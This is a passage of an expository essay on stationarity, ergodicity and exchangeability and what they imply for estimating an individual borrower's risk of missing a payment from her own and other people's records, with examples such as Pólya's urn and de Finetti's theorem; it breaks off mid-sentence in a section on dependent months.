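# Stationarity and the estimation of personal risk from past data

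## Two ways to learn a person's risk from past records

A process that unfolds over time is stationary when its probabilities do not depend on the date. This matters to anyone who estimates a probability from past records, because the records come from one time and the estimate concerns another. Insurers make such estimates for accidents, hospitals for illness, and courts for reoffending. The estimates can sound very exact. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2018) gives a typical output of a program called Classification of Violence Risk, which states that the likelihood that a named person will commit a violent act in the next several months is between 20 and 32 percent, with a best estimate of 26 percent.

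A hypothetical customer has held a credit card for three years and missed three of her thirty-six monthly payments. Her lender wants to know the probability that she will miss the next one.

The outcome is what actually happens next month, either a payment or a missed payment. A borrower's risk is the probability of the unwanted outcome in a stated period, here one month. Her history is the record of her past outcomes and circumstances in time order. The process is whatever generates the payments and missed payments, including her wages, her rent, her memory for dates and the bank's reminders. Nobody observes the process itself, so the lender can only describe it with probabilities and see how well the description fits.

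Three missed payments in thirty-six is a frequency observed in the past, while the risk of missing next month's payment is a probability, and the two can differ. Even if the risk was the same every month, the borrower could by luck have missed one payment in those three years, or six. A common way to connect the two is to define the probability as the value the frequency would settle on if the trials went on forever. But nobody has an endless sequence, so, as Dawid points out, even the existence of that value is an assumption. Hennig (2020) goes further in *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis*, noting that any finite sequence of results is mathematically compatible with any limit. To infer the risk from the count, the lender has to assume something about how the recorded months relate to the next one.

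### Her own months, or other people's

People usually describe coin tosses as what Dawid calls "repeated trials of the same phenomenon under identical conditions." Thirty-six months of somebody's life hardly fit that description. The lender may need only a weaker assumption, exchangeability, which means that the order of the outcomes makes no difference to the probability of the sequence. The lender can accept this if it has no good reason to distinguish one month from another. It cannot accept this if it suspects that the borrower is slowly running through her savings, just as someone who suspects that a coin is wearing out and starting to favour heads cannot treat the tosses as exchangeable.

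The alternative is to use the records of other borrowers. Dawid illustrates the choice with a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics exam. One could estimate Karl's risk of failing from the rate at which he fails his other exams, or from the rate at which other students fail statistics. Both estimates are defensible for someone who cannot tell the students or the exams apart, but they will usually differ. Only the first reflects Karl's ability, and only the second reflects the difficulty of the statistics exam. Dawid thinks one ought to use all of this information together, but concedes that it is far from obvious how.

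The borrower's case has the same structure, except that months come in order, unlike the examinations in Dawid's account. So each source depends on a different thing staying constant over time.

If the lender uses her own monthly records, the probabilities of her possible outcomes must be the same next month as in the months on record, though the outcomes themselves may vary. If she lost her job last week, even accurate records from the past three years describe her in a different situation.

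If the lender uses other people's records, the estimate can remain sound even if the borrower changes a good deal. It depends on a relation between features and outcomes: people with a given income, balance and number of recent late payments miss the next payment at a certain rate. This relation must hold for the borrower too, so she must not differ from those people in some important respect that the records leave out. (Which people to count as "like her" is a hard question, known as the reference class problem.) The relation must also stay the same from the period their records cover to the period being predicted for her. Losing her job need not ruin the estimate, provided that employment is among the features and the lender has seen enough other people lose their jobs. The dangerous change is in what a feature means. If a government lets everyone postpone payments for half a year, a record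 without late payments no longer identifies people who can pay, and this affects the estimates for all borrowers at once.

Real credit models use both a borrower's own history and other borrowers' records. A widely used dataset from Taiwan, which *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) still uses, covers 30,000 card holders. Each has 23 features, including six months of repayment status, bill amounts and payments, and a label that shows whether the person defaulted in the following month. About 22% did. In *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022), the most important feature was the latest month's repayment status, on a scale from "no consumption" through "paid in full" to a delay of nine months or more. A borrower's own history therefore strongly influences the prediction, but the model learns from other borrowers how likely someone with that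 history is to default. For example, it learns from their records what a late September payment implies about October.

### How a model learns from other borrowers

Such a model is "supervised", which means that every past case it learns from comes with the right answer.

1. Collect past cases, each with its features *x* (income, balance, recent payments) and its label *y* (defaulted or not).
2. Set some of them aside. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* divided the Taiwanese card holders at random, 75% for training and 25% for testing.
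3. Train. An algorithm searches through a family of functions for one whose predictions on the training cases have a low average loss. The loss ℓ is a number for how wrong a prediction is; in the simplest version it is 0 for a correct classification and 1 for a mistake.
4. Test. Run the finished function *f* on the *n* cases set aside and average the losses: (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*).
5. If the result is good enough, apply *f* to borrowers whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

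Hardt, in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. The split is needed because a model that does well on its training cases may do badly on new ones. von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the example of measured points that lie nearly on a straight line. A wiggly enough curve can pass through every point, for a training error of zero, and still predict the next point badly if the true relationship is the straight line. A credit model can memorise its training borrowers in the same way, and testing it on borrowers kept out of the training data exposes this.

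The lender cares more about future borrowers than about those particular cases, so it hopes to learn the expected error from the test. This is E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)], the average loss over all the cases that could turn up. (Learning theorists call this the "risk" of the model, which is different from the borrower's risk of missing a payment.) In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) list three conditions that are together sufficient for reading the test result this way: the test cases are independent of the model, there are enough of them, and they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they are drawn independently from the same distribution over features and labels.

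A distribution here assigns probabilities to every combination of features and label. It determines how common each kind of borrower is and the probability that each kind defaults, written P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*). "Identically distributed" means that every case comes from the same distribution, whether it is in the training data, the test data or next year's applications. "Independent" means that, given the distribution, one borrower's case carries no information about another's. If both conditions hold, the law of large numbers implies that the average loss on a large test set will probably be close to the expected error.

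As von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain, the standard theory allows the distribution to have any shape, and the label may be partly random even when the features are fully known, in which case even the best possible classifier makes mistakes. But the distribution must stay fixed, and the theory has no time parameter and no ordering of the cases. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) observes that practitioners often treat the i.i.d. requirement as a minor detail, although it guarantees that the correlations in the training data will reappear later. Weaker assumptions can replace it. Freiesleben and Zezulka mention random sampling from a population and, for time series, stationarity or ergodicity (roughly, that one long history shows the same averages as the whole set of possible histories), but all of these still require something to stay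 fixed.

The usual random split cannot show a lender whether past patterns will hold for future borrowers, because it makes the two parts of the data alike however conditions later change. The Taiwanese records, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), come from a single bank, run from April to October 2005, and followed a wave of defaults connected with the over-issuing and overuse of credit cards. Good results on the held-out quarter of these records therefore show only that a model can predict defaults among other customers of that bank around that time. The assumption that borrowers default independently also looks doubtful, since a credit bust pushes many of them into default together.

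### Does the distribution exist?

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes the theory's standard assumption as a "true but unknown distribution" that governs the cases. In *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2026), Höltgen and Williamson deny that such a distribution exists when the cases are people, and they would not assume one even as an idealisation. They therefore think lenders have a more basic problem than failing to check carefully whether the distribution has shifted. They accept the assumption for roulette wheels and random-number generators, which are stable enough for the fiction to be useful.

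Suppose, they argue, that the true distribution is the full record of a population, such as everybody in the United States over ten years, and that the lender's data are a sample of it. The choice of ten years rather than twenty needs a reason, because when only a few people share a detailed set of features, their default rate can depend heavily on the period chosen. A worse problem arises if only three people in the population fit some very favourable description with a high income, and two of them happened to default. The "true" probability of default for that description is then 2/3. No sensible lender would want to learn this number, or turn down a fourth such applicant because of it. Lenders want to learn general patterns from the data, such as the tendency of people with higher incomes to default less.

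In another experiment, they trained pairs of models on census income data from the four largest American states, one on 2017 alone and the other on 2014 to 2017, and compared their predictions for 2018. For the tuned models, about 10% of the predictions differed by at least 10% between the two. Overall accuracy hardly depended on which years were used, so it doesn't help in choosing between the two training periods, even though the choice changes the predictions for a fair number of individuals.

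Höltgen and Williamson use a theorem about finite populations to explain why machine learning can work even if there is no underlying distribution. They consider all the cases, past and future, and draw *l* of them for training, leaving *k*, with *k* at least as large as *l*. They then count the possible draws without assigning them any probabilities. A draw is misleading if some function in the family of functions being considered has an error on the remaining cases that differs from its error on the training cases by more than ε. The share of misleading draws is below 9 · ((2*l*)^*h* / *h*!) · exp(−ε²*l*/4), where *h* measures how flexible the family is. This bound is tiny for large *l*, so in nearly every possible draw, a function that does well on the training cases also does well on the rest. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026) also derives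 its error bounds without probabilities, and leaves any assumption about distributions to the end of the analysis.

The theorem does not protect the lender against change over time. The lender's training cases are the ones that came first, and if borrowers are changing, these cases may be one of the rare bad draws from the urn. Counting draws cannot rule that out. Höltgen and Williamson say that treating all draws as equally probable would be an additional assumption, and that without some assumption about the future nobody can say how good predictions will be in absolute terms. They remove the true distribution from the theory, but not the need for stability.

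A defender of the i.i.d. assumption can agree that the distribution does not exist and still use the model. Hennig considers it a category error to ask whether a probability model is true of reality. In Hennig's view, models are tools for thinking, and a statistician who uses one thinks of the world as if it behaved that way. Gelman (2025), in *Why probability probably doesn't exist*, compares probabilities to straight lines, which do not exist in the physical world either. A modeller derives predictions from the model, compares them with reality, and uses the discrepancies to improve it. Meng (2022), in *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"*, calls most of the probabilities in statistical work "device probabilities" and says that all of them "are problematic, but some are problem-solving." On this view, the three rich applicants do not count against the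 i.i.d. model. The model itself implies that an estimate from three cases is too imprecise to be useful, and a competent modeller would also draw on data from similar borrowers.

That seems right about the three applicants, but it is less reassuring about time. The defence relies on checking the model against what happens, and a model does not always allow that check. In Hennig's own example, somebody who starts from exchangeability sees 100 ones in a row, then 150 zeroes, then 15 more ones. Anyone can see that the results come in runs and that the next is likely to be a one, but a person who updates strictly within the assumption must go on ignoring the order. Likewise, a lender who treats a borrower's months as exchangeable would give three missed payments the same weight whether they fell three years ago or in the last quarter, and could notice the difference only by stepping outside the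 model.

Höltgen and Williamson answer "all models are wrong" by saying that we need to know how they are wrong to anticipate when they will fail. They also worry that assuming a true distribution makes it sound reasonable to claim that a model's predictions track real chances. For example, when critics attacked a model that the Austrian employment service had built to help allocate job training, the service replied that its predictions followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible." Höltgen and Williamson do not object to judging people partly by data about others, which human decision-makers also do, and they want to keep testing models.

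The dispute matters little to a lender with ten thousand customers, because both sides would judge the model by whether about 20% of the customers given a 20% risk go on to miss a payment. Höltgen (2024), in *Practical foundations for probability*, argues that this sort of agreement, checked on finite sets of predictions, is enough to make probabilities useful for decisions, even if they don't approximate true ones. The dispute matters more to a single borrower. If her 20% approximates a true probability, the lender can blame any mismatch on a shortage of data. If it does not, the number depends on which features the lender recorded and which years of data it used for training, and a lender that turns her down has to defend those choices.

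## What stationarity requires

A borrower's payments can form a stationary process even if she has long bad spells or becomes more likely to miss a payment after each one she misses. Stationarity requires that the probabilities someone would assign to her payments before seeing any of her record be the same whatever month the record starts in.

Write *X*ₜ = 1 if the borrower misses her payment in month *t*, and *X*ₜ = 0 if she pays. The process is strictly stationary if

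P(*X*₁ = *a*₁, …, *X*ₖ = *a*ₖ) = P(*X*ₜ₊₁ = *a*₁, …, *X*ₜ₊ₖ = *a*ₖ)

for every length *k*, every pattern *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ of zeros and ones, and every shift *t*. For *k* = 1 this means that the probability of a missed payment is the same in every month. For *k* = 2 the probability of missing two months in a row must be the same too, and so on for longer patterns. If her missed payments used to be scattered and now tend to come in clusters, the process is not stationary, even if she misses as many as before.

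Weak stationarity requires only that the average E[*X*ₜ] equal the same μ in every month and that the covariance Cov(*X*ₛ, *X*ₜ) depend only on the gap |*s* − *t*|. For a borrower, the probability of missing a payment and the probability of missing two payments a given number of months apart must then stay the same over time, but the probabilities of patterns across three or more months may still change with the date. *Prediction-powered inference for time series across space* (Rizvi, Burt and colleagues, 2026) uses weak stationarity to study insurance claims that follow bad weather. Strict stationarity implies weak stationarity when the outcomes are zeros and ones. *Stationarity as a Path Property with Applications in Time Series Analysis* (Shen and Wirjanto, 2015) notes that researchers do not always make clear which of the two a test is for.

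Ergodicity, a further property, connects the frequencies in a record to probabilities. A stationary process is ergodic if, with probability 1, the frequency of every pattern in a single history approaches that pattern's probability as the history grows. In *A criterion for hypothesis testing for stationary processes*, Ryabko (2009) counts patterns by sliding a window along the record. In the record 0001, the pattern 00 appears in two of the three possible positions, so its frequency is 2/3.

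A process is mixing if events far apart in time are nearly independent. For any two events A and B, the probability that A happens now and B happens *n* months later approaches P(A) · P(B) as *n* grows. Every mixing process is ergodic, but not every ergodic process is mixing. For example, a borrower might alternate between paying and missing a payment, with a coin toss deciding which she does first. The probability of a missed payment is 1/2 in every month, and so is the long-run frequency. Her payment record is ergodic but not mixing, because anyone who sees one month knows what she will do in every later month.

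The lender needed exchangeability to ignore the order of the months. If the sequence can go on for ever, exchangeability implies stationarity, because moving a pattern to a later date is one way of reordering the months. Stationarity does not imply exchangeability, however. The alternating borrower's record is stationary, but it has a probability of 1/2 of being miss, pay, miss, pay and no chance of being miss, miss, pay, pay, which has the same outcomes in a different order.

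### The ergodic theorem

The ergodic theorem states that in any stationary process the frequency of each pattern converges, with probability 1, to some value. That value is the pattern's probability if the process is ergodic, but otherwise it can differ from one history to another. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (Ryabko, 2019) explains the general case with the ergodic decomposition theorem, which states that every stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones. This is equivalent to picking an ergodic process at random and using it to generate the whole history. Somebody who watches one history therefore sees only one of the ergodic processes and learns nothing about the others that might have been picked.

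The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Ryabko stresses that frequencies in a stationary ergodic process can converge arbitrarily slowly. A lender therefore cannot work out from stationarity and ergodicity alone how far the frequency in a given number of months may lie from the probability. Even in well-behaved cases the error can be large. Rizvi and colleagues imagine a place with a storm every two years on average, where each storm costs an insurer 10% of the insured value, so the true mean cost is 5% a year. An insurer with five years of records containing only one storm would estimate it at 2%.

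### Two kinds of borrower

Suppose that half of all borrowers miss each payment with probability 10% and the other half with probability 50%, independently from month to month, and that nobody ever switches groups. A borrower picked at random has a 30% probability of missing her payment in any given month. The probability that she misses both of any two given payments is the average of 1% and 25%, which is 13%, whichever two months they are. The probability of any longer pattern is also an average of two numbers that don't depend on when the pattern starts, so the process is strictly stationary.

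However, the frequency approaches 10% for half of the borrowers and 50% for the others, so it approaches 30% for nobody. The process is a mixture of two ergodic processes, and Ryabko notes that such a mixture is always stationary but never ergodic.

The problem is that the covariance between two months does not shrink as the distance between them grows. It is 0.13 − 0.3² = 0.04 for neighbouring months and for months thirty years apart, because the borrower's kind affects both. Rizvi and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the covariances at all distances to have a finite sum, which is enough to make the long-run average settle at the mean. Here the sum is infinite, because the covariance is 0.04 at every distance.

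Whether the process is ergodic also depends on what one counts as the process. The payments of one particular borrower of the 50% kind are ergodic. Ergodicity fails only when picking the borrower is part of the chance mechanism, as it is for a lender dealing with a new applicant. Psychologists often include sameness across people in the definition. In Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), *Ergodicity in psychology*, ergodicity requires both that each person's process is stationary and that everyone has the same one. For the new applicant, 30% is the right number to use, and about 30% of many such applicants will miss their first payment, but 30% is not the individual risk of any one of them.

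### Seasons and trends

Suppose instead that a borrower's risk is 16% every January, when the Christmas bills arrive, and 8% in every other month. This is not stationary, since the probability of a missed payment depends on the date. But a lender who knows the pattern can predict her payments as well as anyone could. The same goes for a borrower whose risk starts at 5% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each month, to reach 8.6% after three years. (The rise cannot continue for ever, as it would pass 100% after about 79 years.)

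These risks are predictable because the size of the January effect or the slope of the rise stays fixed. Hamaker's *Stationarity* (2025) treats non-stationarity as an interesting feature of a process, not generally as a problem, and suggests adding a trend or a cycle to the model. A lender could also compare Januaries only with other Januaries, though a three-year record contains just three.

Removing the dates makes the seasonal risk stationary. Shen and Wirjanto give the example of a regular wave, sin(*nθ* + *φ*), which is a stationary process if the starting point *φ* is equally likely to be anywhere in the cycle. Similarly, an analyst who receives a borrower's record without dates, starting in a random month, should give each month the same probability of a missed payment, about 8.7%. The borrower's risk still depends on the season, but the analyst can't tell which month is which.

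### Good spells and bad spells

A third borrower alternates between calm and strained periods. Her risk of missing a monthly payment is 2% when she is calm and 30% when she is strained. A calm month has a 2% chance of being followed by a strained one, and a strained month has an 8% chance of being followed by a calm one, so calm periods last 50 months on average and strained periods 12.5. Her record might show four years with hardly any missed payments and then a year with four missed, and most people who saw it would conclude that something had changed.

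The process can still be stationary even though her risk changes when she is under strain. In the long run she spends a fifth of her time under strain. If the record begins at a random point in her life, the probability that she is strained is 20% in every month, and her overall risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. Hamaker notes that such "regime-switching" processes are usually stationary if the switching is random and the process within each regime is stationary. They are not stationary if the switching follows a timetable, such as weekdays and weekends, or if one of the regimes is permanent once entered. A chronic illness might be such a regime, since the probability of having it then keeps rising with time.

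This process is also mixing, unlike the one with two fixed kinds of borrower. With these switching probabilities, the covariance between two months shrinks by a tenth for each additional month between them, to about 28% of its initial size after a year and about 2% after three. Every borrower of this sort eventually shows the same frequency, 7.6%.

A lender who used 7.6% for next month's payment would still predict poorly, because the borrower's risk next month is close to either 2% or 30%, depending on her present state. Stationarity means that the overall probabilities and the rules for moving between the states stay constant, but her risk given her recent past can still change. Her risk can therefore rise even though the process is stationary, and when it does, the lender should give more weight to her recent months.

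A stationary process can also look non-stationary. Hamaker describes processes that drift back towards their usual level after an unusual shock pushes them far from it. On a graph the return looks like a trend, although the rules that generate the values have not changed. Hamaker therefore insists that stationarity is a property of whatever generates the data, and that a plot is not enough to establish it.

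### Pólya's urn

An urn starts with one red ball and one white ball. After each random draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. If red stands for a missed payment, the urn describes a borrower for whom each missed payment raises the probability of missing the next (perhaps through late fees) and each payment made lowers it. The probability of missing the first payment is 1/2. It rises to 2/3 if she misses the first, and to 3/4 if she misses the first two. After *r* missed payments in *n* months, the urn holds *r* + 1 red balls out of *n* + 2, so the probability of missing the next payment is (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For three missed payments in thirty-six months, that is 4/38, or about 10.5%.

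The risk changes every month, and yet the order of the outcomes makes no difference. Miss, miss, pay has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Pay, miss, miss has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. To see why this always works, take any sequence with *r* missed payments and *s* payments made, where *r* + *s* = *n*. The denominators are 2, 3, …, *n* + 1 whatever happens. The missed payments contribute the numerators 1, 2, …, *r*, and the payments made contribute 1, 2, …, *s*, whenever they occur. The probability of the sequence is therefore

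*r*! *s*! / (*n* + 1)!

which depends only on the two totals. The sequence is exchangeable and hence stationary. Before anyone has seen the record, the probability of a missed payment is 1/2 in every month.

Now take a borrower whose risk *p* never changes, and a lender who has no idea what it is and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the lender knew *p*, the probability of a sequence with *r* missed payments and *s* payments made would be *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^*s*. Averaged over all values of *p*, it is

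∫₀¹ *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^*s* d*p* = *r*! *s*! / (*n* + 1)!

This is the same formula, so the two borrowers produce every possible record with the same probability. The sequence 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 applies to both, but in the urn it describes a risk that rises with each missed payment, while with the fixed risk it describes what a lender should estimate that risk to be as missed payments accumulate.

The lender cannot tell the two apart from payment data alone, however many borrowers it has or however long their records are. A million separate urns yield the same mixture of good and bad records as a million fixed risks spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the difference matters if the lender wants to intervene. Suppose it paid the bill for some randomly chosen borrowers in months when they would have missed it, and this counted as a payment made. This would lower their later risk in the urn but leave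 a fixed risk unchanged. To tell the cases apart, the lender needs an experiment of this kind or knowledge of how missed payments come about.

The equivalence holds only for this kind of reinforcement, where every past outcome always counts equally. If recent missed payments count for more than old ones, or if the risk rises with the calendar, some orders of the same outcomes become more probable than others, and enough data can reveal this.

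### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that the urn is an instance of a general rule. If an endless sequence of zeros and ones is exchangeable, there is a distribution *F* over the possible risks *p* such that any sequence of *n* outcomes with *r* ones has probability

∫ *p*^*r* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *r*) d*F*(*p*).

The sequence behaves as if somebody had picked a risk at random from *F* and then kept it fixed, with the outcomes independent of one another. For Pólya's urn, *F* is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The population with two kinds of borrower is also exchangeable, and its *F* puts half its weight on 10% and half on 50%.

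De Finetti's theorem is the Bayesian counterpart of the ergodic decomposition. Just as stationary processes are mixtures of ergodic ones, exchangeable processes are mixtures of independent trials with a constant risk. In Dawid's account, the theorem is about a person's beliefs. Someone who thinks the order of the outcomes does not affect their joint probability must be certain that a limiting frequency exists. If that person somehow learned its value, they would have to use it as the probability of each outcome, and so would everyone else who judged the sequence exchangeable, whatever their initial opinions about *p*. The "fixed unknown risk" thus follows from a judgement about order, so nobody has to assume it as a fact about the borrower.

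In de Finetti's theorem, the certainty that a limiting frequency exists comes from the judgement that the sequence is exchangeable, not from any evidence. The theorem also requires the sequence to be endless. If one draws two balls without replacement from an urn with one red and one white, the draws are exchangeable, but the second always has the opposite colour to the first, and no mixture of independent trials behaves like that. The borrower's months will run out too, so the lender has to suppose that they could have gone on indefinitely.

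The stationary processes described so far combine the other three properties in different ways:

| Stationary process | Ergodic | Mixing | Exchangeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent months with one fixed, known risk | yes | yes | yes |
| Strict alternation with a random start | yes | no | no |
| Random switching between calm and strained periods | yes | yes | no |
| Two fixed kinds of borrower | no | no | yes |
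| Pólya's urn | no | no | yes |

De Finetti's theorem implies that a process can be both exchangeable and ergodic only if its outcomes are independent, with the same risk each time.

### The length and detail of the record

Whether a person's life looks stationary depends on how long one watches and how finely one measures. Hamaker thinks most processes psychologists study are not stationary over a whole lifetime, because people learn at the start and often decline towards the end. Over shorter periods, many of these processes may be approximately stationary. One of Hamaker's imaginary researchers studies mood from day to day. Over two weeks, he only has to consider differences between days of the week. Over several months he also expects a monthly pattern, and over a longer period a seasonal one.

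Finer measurement can also reveal change. Another of these researchers asks people each evening how tired they were that day. Tiredness is high on waking, lower after coffee and higher again after lunch, but the evening question averages over these changes, and the daily answers may well be stationary. A third studies how much two old friends confide in each other. She expects the amount to fluctuate from one meeting to the next without lasting change, but each conversation starts with light, rapid exchanges, moves on to longer, more emotional stretches, and ends lightly again.

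A lender's monthly records average out the changes in a borrower's finances between paydays. This is harmless if the lender only wants to predict whether she will pay within the month. But monthly figures, however stable, can't be used to predict the day on which she is likely to run out of money. Monthly averaging also doesn't remove changes that take years.

A shorter record is not always safer. For the borrower with calm and strained periods, one year from the middle of a strained period looks like a steady risk of 30%, while five years that include the start of the strain look like a permanent change for the worse. It would take several decades of data to show that both states keep coming back, and by then her job, family and income may have changed so much that the probabilities of switching between the states are no longer the same.

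### What anyone can learn from a single record

A lender cannot check for stationarity in the borrower's own payments without further assumptions. Suppose a borrower makes eighteen payments and then misses eighteen. A process that repeats these thirty-six months forever, starting at a random point in the cycle, is stationary and ergodic, and it produces this record with probability 1/36. A nonstationary process whose risk jumps from 0 to 100% in the nineteenth month fits the record better, because it is certain to produce it. In a 2019 book, Ryabko makes the general point that nobody can test a hypothesis against its bare negation, because the negation includes a distribution concentrated on exactly the data observed. A test needs a specific alternative, and specifying one requires further assumptions.

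Shen and Wirjanto note that a stationary process has probability zero of producing an endless series of measurements that always rises, or one with a single peak that it never reaches again. They show that in almost every infinite history of a stationary process, any event of a suitable kind that happens once happens infinitely often, and at a positive long-run rate. One default in an endless and otherwise perfect record would therefore rule out stationarity, but one default in thirty-six months does not.

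In practice, researchers test for stationarity by making substantial further assumptions. The Dickey–Fuller and KPSS tests look for a "unit root", as in a random walk, where each value equals the previous one plus a random shock. The null hypothesis is a unit root in Dickey–Fuller and stationarity in KPSS. Shen and Wirjanto point out that the unit root concept belongs to one family of models, linear autoregressions with finite variance, and does not always suit the general question of whether a series is stationary. Long memory, meaning dependence that fades very slowly, adds to the difficulty because it looks much like real change in the data. *From nonstationarity to stationarity via 1/f noise* (2026) calls telling the two apart "a fundamental challenge".

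Ryabko asks what one can learn from ever longer records, assuming only that they come from stationary ergodic processes. Under this assumption, one can estimate the probability of every pattern. Given three records, one can tell whether the third is more like the first or the second by comparing how often each pattern occurs in them. If one knows that a record consists of two stretches from different processes, one can also find roughly where the first ends by choosing the split at which pattern frequencies before and after differ most.

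A lender that knows a borrower changed once can in principle work out when. But even with unlimited data, it cannot decide whether she changed at all, because frequencies may converge arbitrarily slowly. If the two halves of her record differ, she may have changed, or she may have a stationary process whose frequencies have yet to settle. In *An impossibility result for process discrimination*, Ryabko (2008) proves a closely related result about two separate records. For any procedure meant to decide whether they come from the same process, Ryabko constructs a single process on which it fails. Two independent records of this process look alike up to some length, then different up to a greater length, then alike again, and the procedure never settles on an answer.

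Ergodicity is even harder to test. *Approximation with ergodic processes and testability* (Loh, 2024) proves that if a test wrongly rejects ergodicity at most 5% of the time when a stationary process is ergodic, it also rejects ergodicity at most 5% of the time when the process is not ergodic. This holds for records of any length and for any number of independent records. The proof shows that for any stationary process and any chosen stretch of time, some ergodic process agrees with it over that stretch with a probability as close to 1 as one likes.

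The two kinds of borrower show how this can happen. Suppose that each month every borrower has a one in a billion chance of changing to the other kind. The process is now ergodic, and every borrower's frequency will approach 30%, but only over many billions of months. In three years of records on a million borrowers, there is about a 96% chance that nobody has changed even once. With more borrowers, a smaller chance of changing would give the same result. This makes Loh's theorem much less of a problem in practice, because a lender only needs to know whether people stay the same kind for the length of a loan, and the records provide evidence about that.

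Some other properties can be tested. Loh points to existing tests of ergodicity for Markov processes, in which the future depends on the past only through the present state. Ryabko (in the 2009 paper) shows that one can test whether a process depends only on its last *k* outcomes, for any given *k*. *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process* (2021) gives a test of whether the outcomes in a single sequence are independent and identically distributed. The test estimates how strongly different parts of the sequence depend on one another and compares the estimate with a threshold that shrinks as the data accumulate. With probability 1, its result is eventually correct. But the tests for Markov processes assume the Markov property, and the other two assume that the sequence is stationary and ergodic.

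Testing is harder with two sequences than with one. Yao (2026), in *Independence Is Not Always Consistently Testable*, settled a question left open in Ryabko's book about whether one can test if two sequences, such as the payments of a husband and wife, are independent. Yao assumes that the pair of sequences is stationary and ergodic, and proves that no test works in every case. Any test that eventually detects every kind of dependence will also raise false alarms for some independent pair. However long the record grows, the probability of a false alarm for that pair keeps returning to about one half or more.

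The processes in these proofs are contrived, and nobody supposes that a borrower's payments were designed to defeat a statistical procedure. If the lender is willing to assume that changes come suddenly and that frequencies settle within a year or so, it can use ordinary methods to look for a change. But that assumption has to come from knowledge about borrowers. Ryabko agrees that the choice of a model lies outside mathematics, and recommends assumptions that can reasonably be expected to hold in the application. Ryabko also thinks that stationarity is simple to assess, which is hard to reconcile with Hamaker's warning about judging by eye. When the data are about people, Hamaker's caution seems the better guide. If our borrower misses three payments in a row, the lender will probably learn more by calling to ask whether she has lost her job than by running any test on the thirty-six months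 of data.

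## How much history one person's probability needs

Suppose the lender knows two things it could not test: the borrower's risk of missing a payment is the same every month, and the months are independent. It only has to estimate her monthly risk, which is actually 5%. Its estimate is the share of recorded months in which she missed a payment.

### A risk that never changes

If a missed payment again counts as 1 and a made payment as 0, each month's outcome has variance *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her risk of missing that month's payment. The share of payments missed over *n* independent months then has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The square root of this is the standard error, which is roughly how far the share typically lies from the true risk. For a risk of 5%, the standard error is 6.3 percentage points after 12 months, 2.8 after 60 and 0.9 after 600.

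After one year, the typical error is therefore larger than the 5% risk itself. The borrower has a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of making all twelve payments, in which case the lender's estimate is 0%. She has a 34% chance of missing exactly one, which gives an estimate of 8.3%. No twelve-month record can produce an estimate of exactly 5%, since 5% of twelve payments is 0.6 of a payment.

A borrower with a constant 5% risk of missing each monthly payment will miss three or more in three years about 27% of the time, so the customer who missed three of thirty-six could easily be such a borrower. Wilson's formula, which Imrey and Dawid (2014) explain in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, gives a 95% confidence interval for her risk of about 3% to 22%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95% of samples. Most lenders would want to treat a 3% borrower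 and a 22% borrower very differently.

Halving the error takes four times as many months of data. A textbook chapter, *Behavior of Confidence Intervals for a Proportion*, rearranges the formula to give the sample size for a margin of error *m* at 95% confidence: *n* = (1.96/*m*)² *p*(1 − *p*). To estimate a 5% risk to within 2 percentage points, the lender needs 457 months of data, or 38 years. To estimate it to within 1 point, the lender needs 152 years.

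Many borrowers have never missed a payment, and the standard error is no use for them because a frequency of zero gives an error of zero. Statisticians instead use the "rule of three", which sets the upper limit for the risk *p* at the value where a clean record of *n* payments would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* for small risks, the limit is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. A hundred operations without a death are compatible with a death rate as high as 3%.

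After 36 clean months, the upper limit on the borrower's risk is about 8%, and after 60 it is 5%. The approximation is poor for 12 months, where the exact limit is 22%. A lender therefore learns very little from a clean year. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes that even these limits require independent events and a constant probability.

### Months that depend on one another

Missed payments tend to come in clusters, because the cause of one often persists into the next month. Imrey and Dawid expect the same of repeated violence. They think observations of one person that are close in time will probably be more alike than distant ones, which would make Wilson's formula inappropriate.

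*Confidence Limits for Digital Error Rates from Dependent Transmissions* (Crow and Miles, 1977) works out how dependence affects estimates of the error rate in digital transmissions, where errors come in bursts. Its model uses the error rate *p* and the probability λ of an error immediately after another error. The correlation between successive transmissions is then *r* = (λ − *p*)/(1 − *p*). If a borrower's overall risk of missing a payment is 5% and the correlation is 0.5, her risk is 52.5% after a missed payment and 2.5% after a payment made.

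To see what this does to the estimate, one needs the correlation at every distance. Muia and Longla (2024), in *A Point on Discrete versus Continuous State-Space Markov Chains*, derive the probabilities for two outcomes *k* steps apart in this kind of chain, and the correlation comes out as *r*^*k*. The general formula in *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) multiplies the variance of a long average by 1 plus twice the sum of the correlations at all distances. Here the sum is *r*/(1 − *r*), so the multiplier is (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*). In other words, *n* months are worth only about

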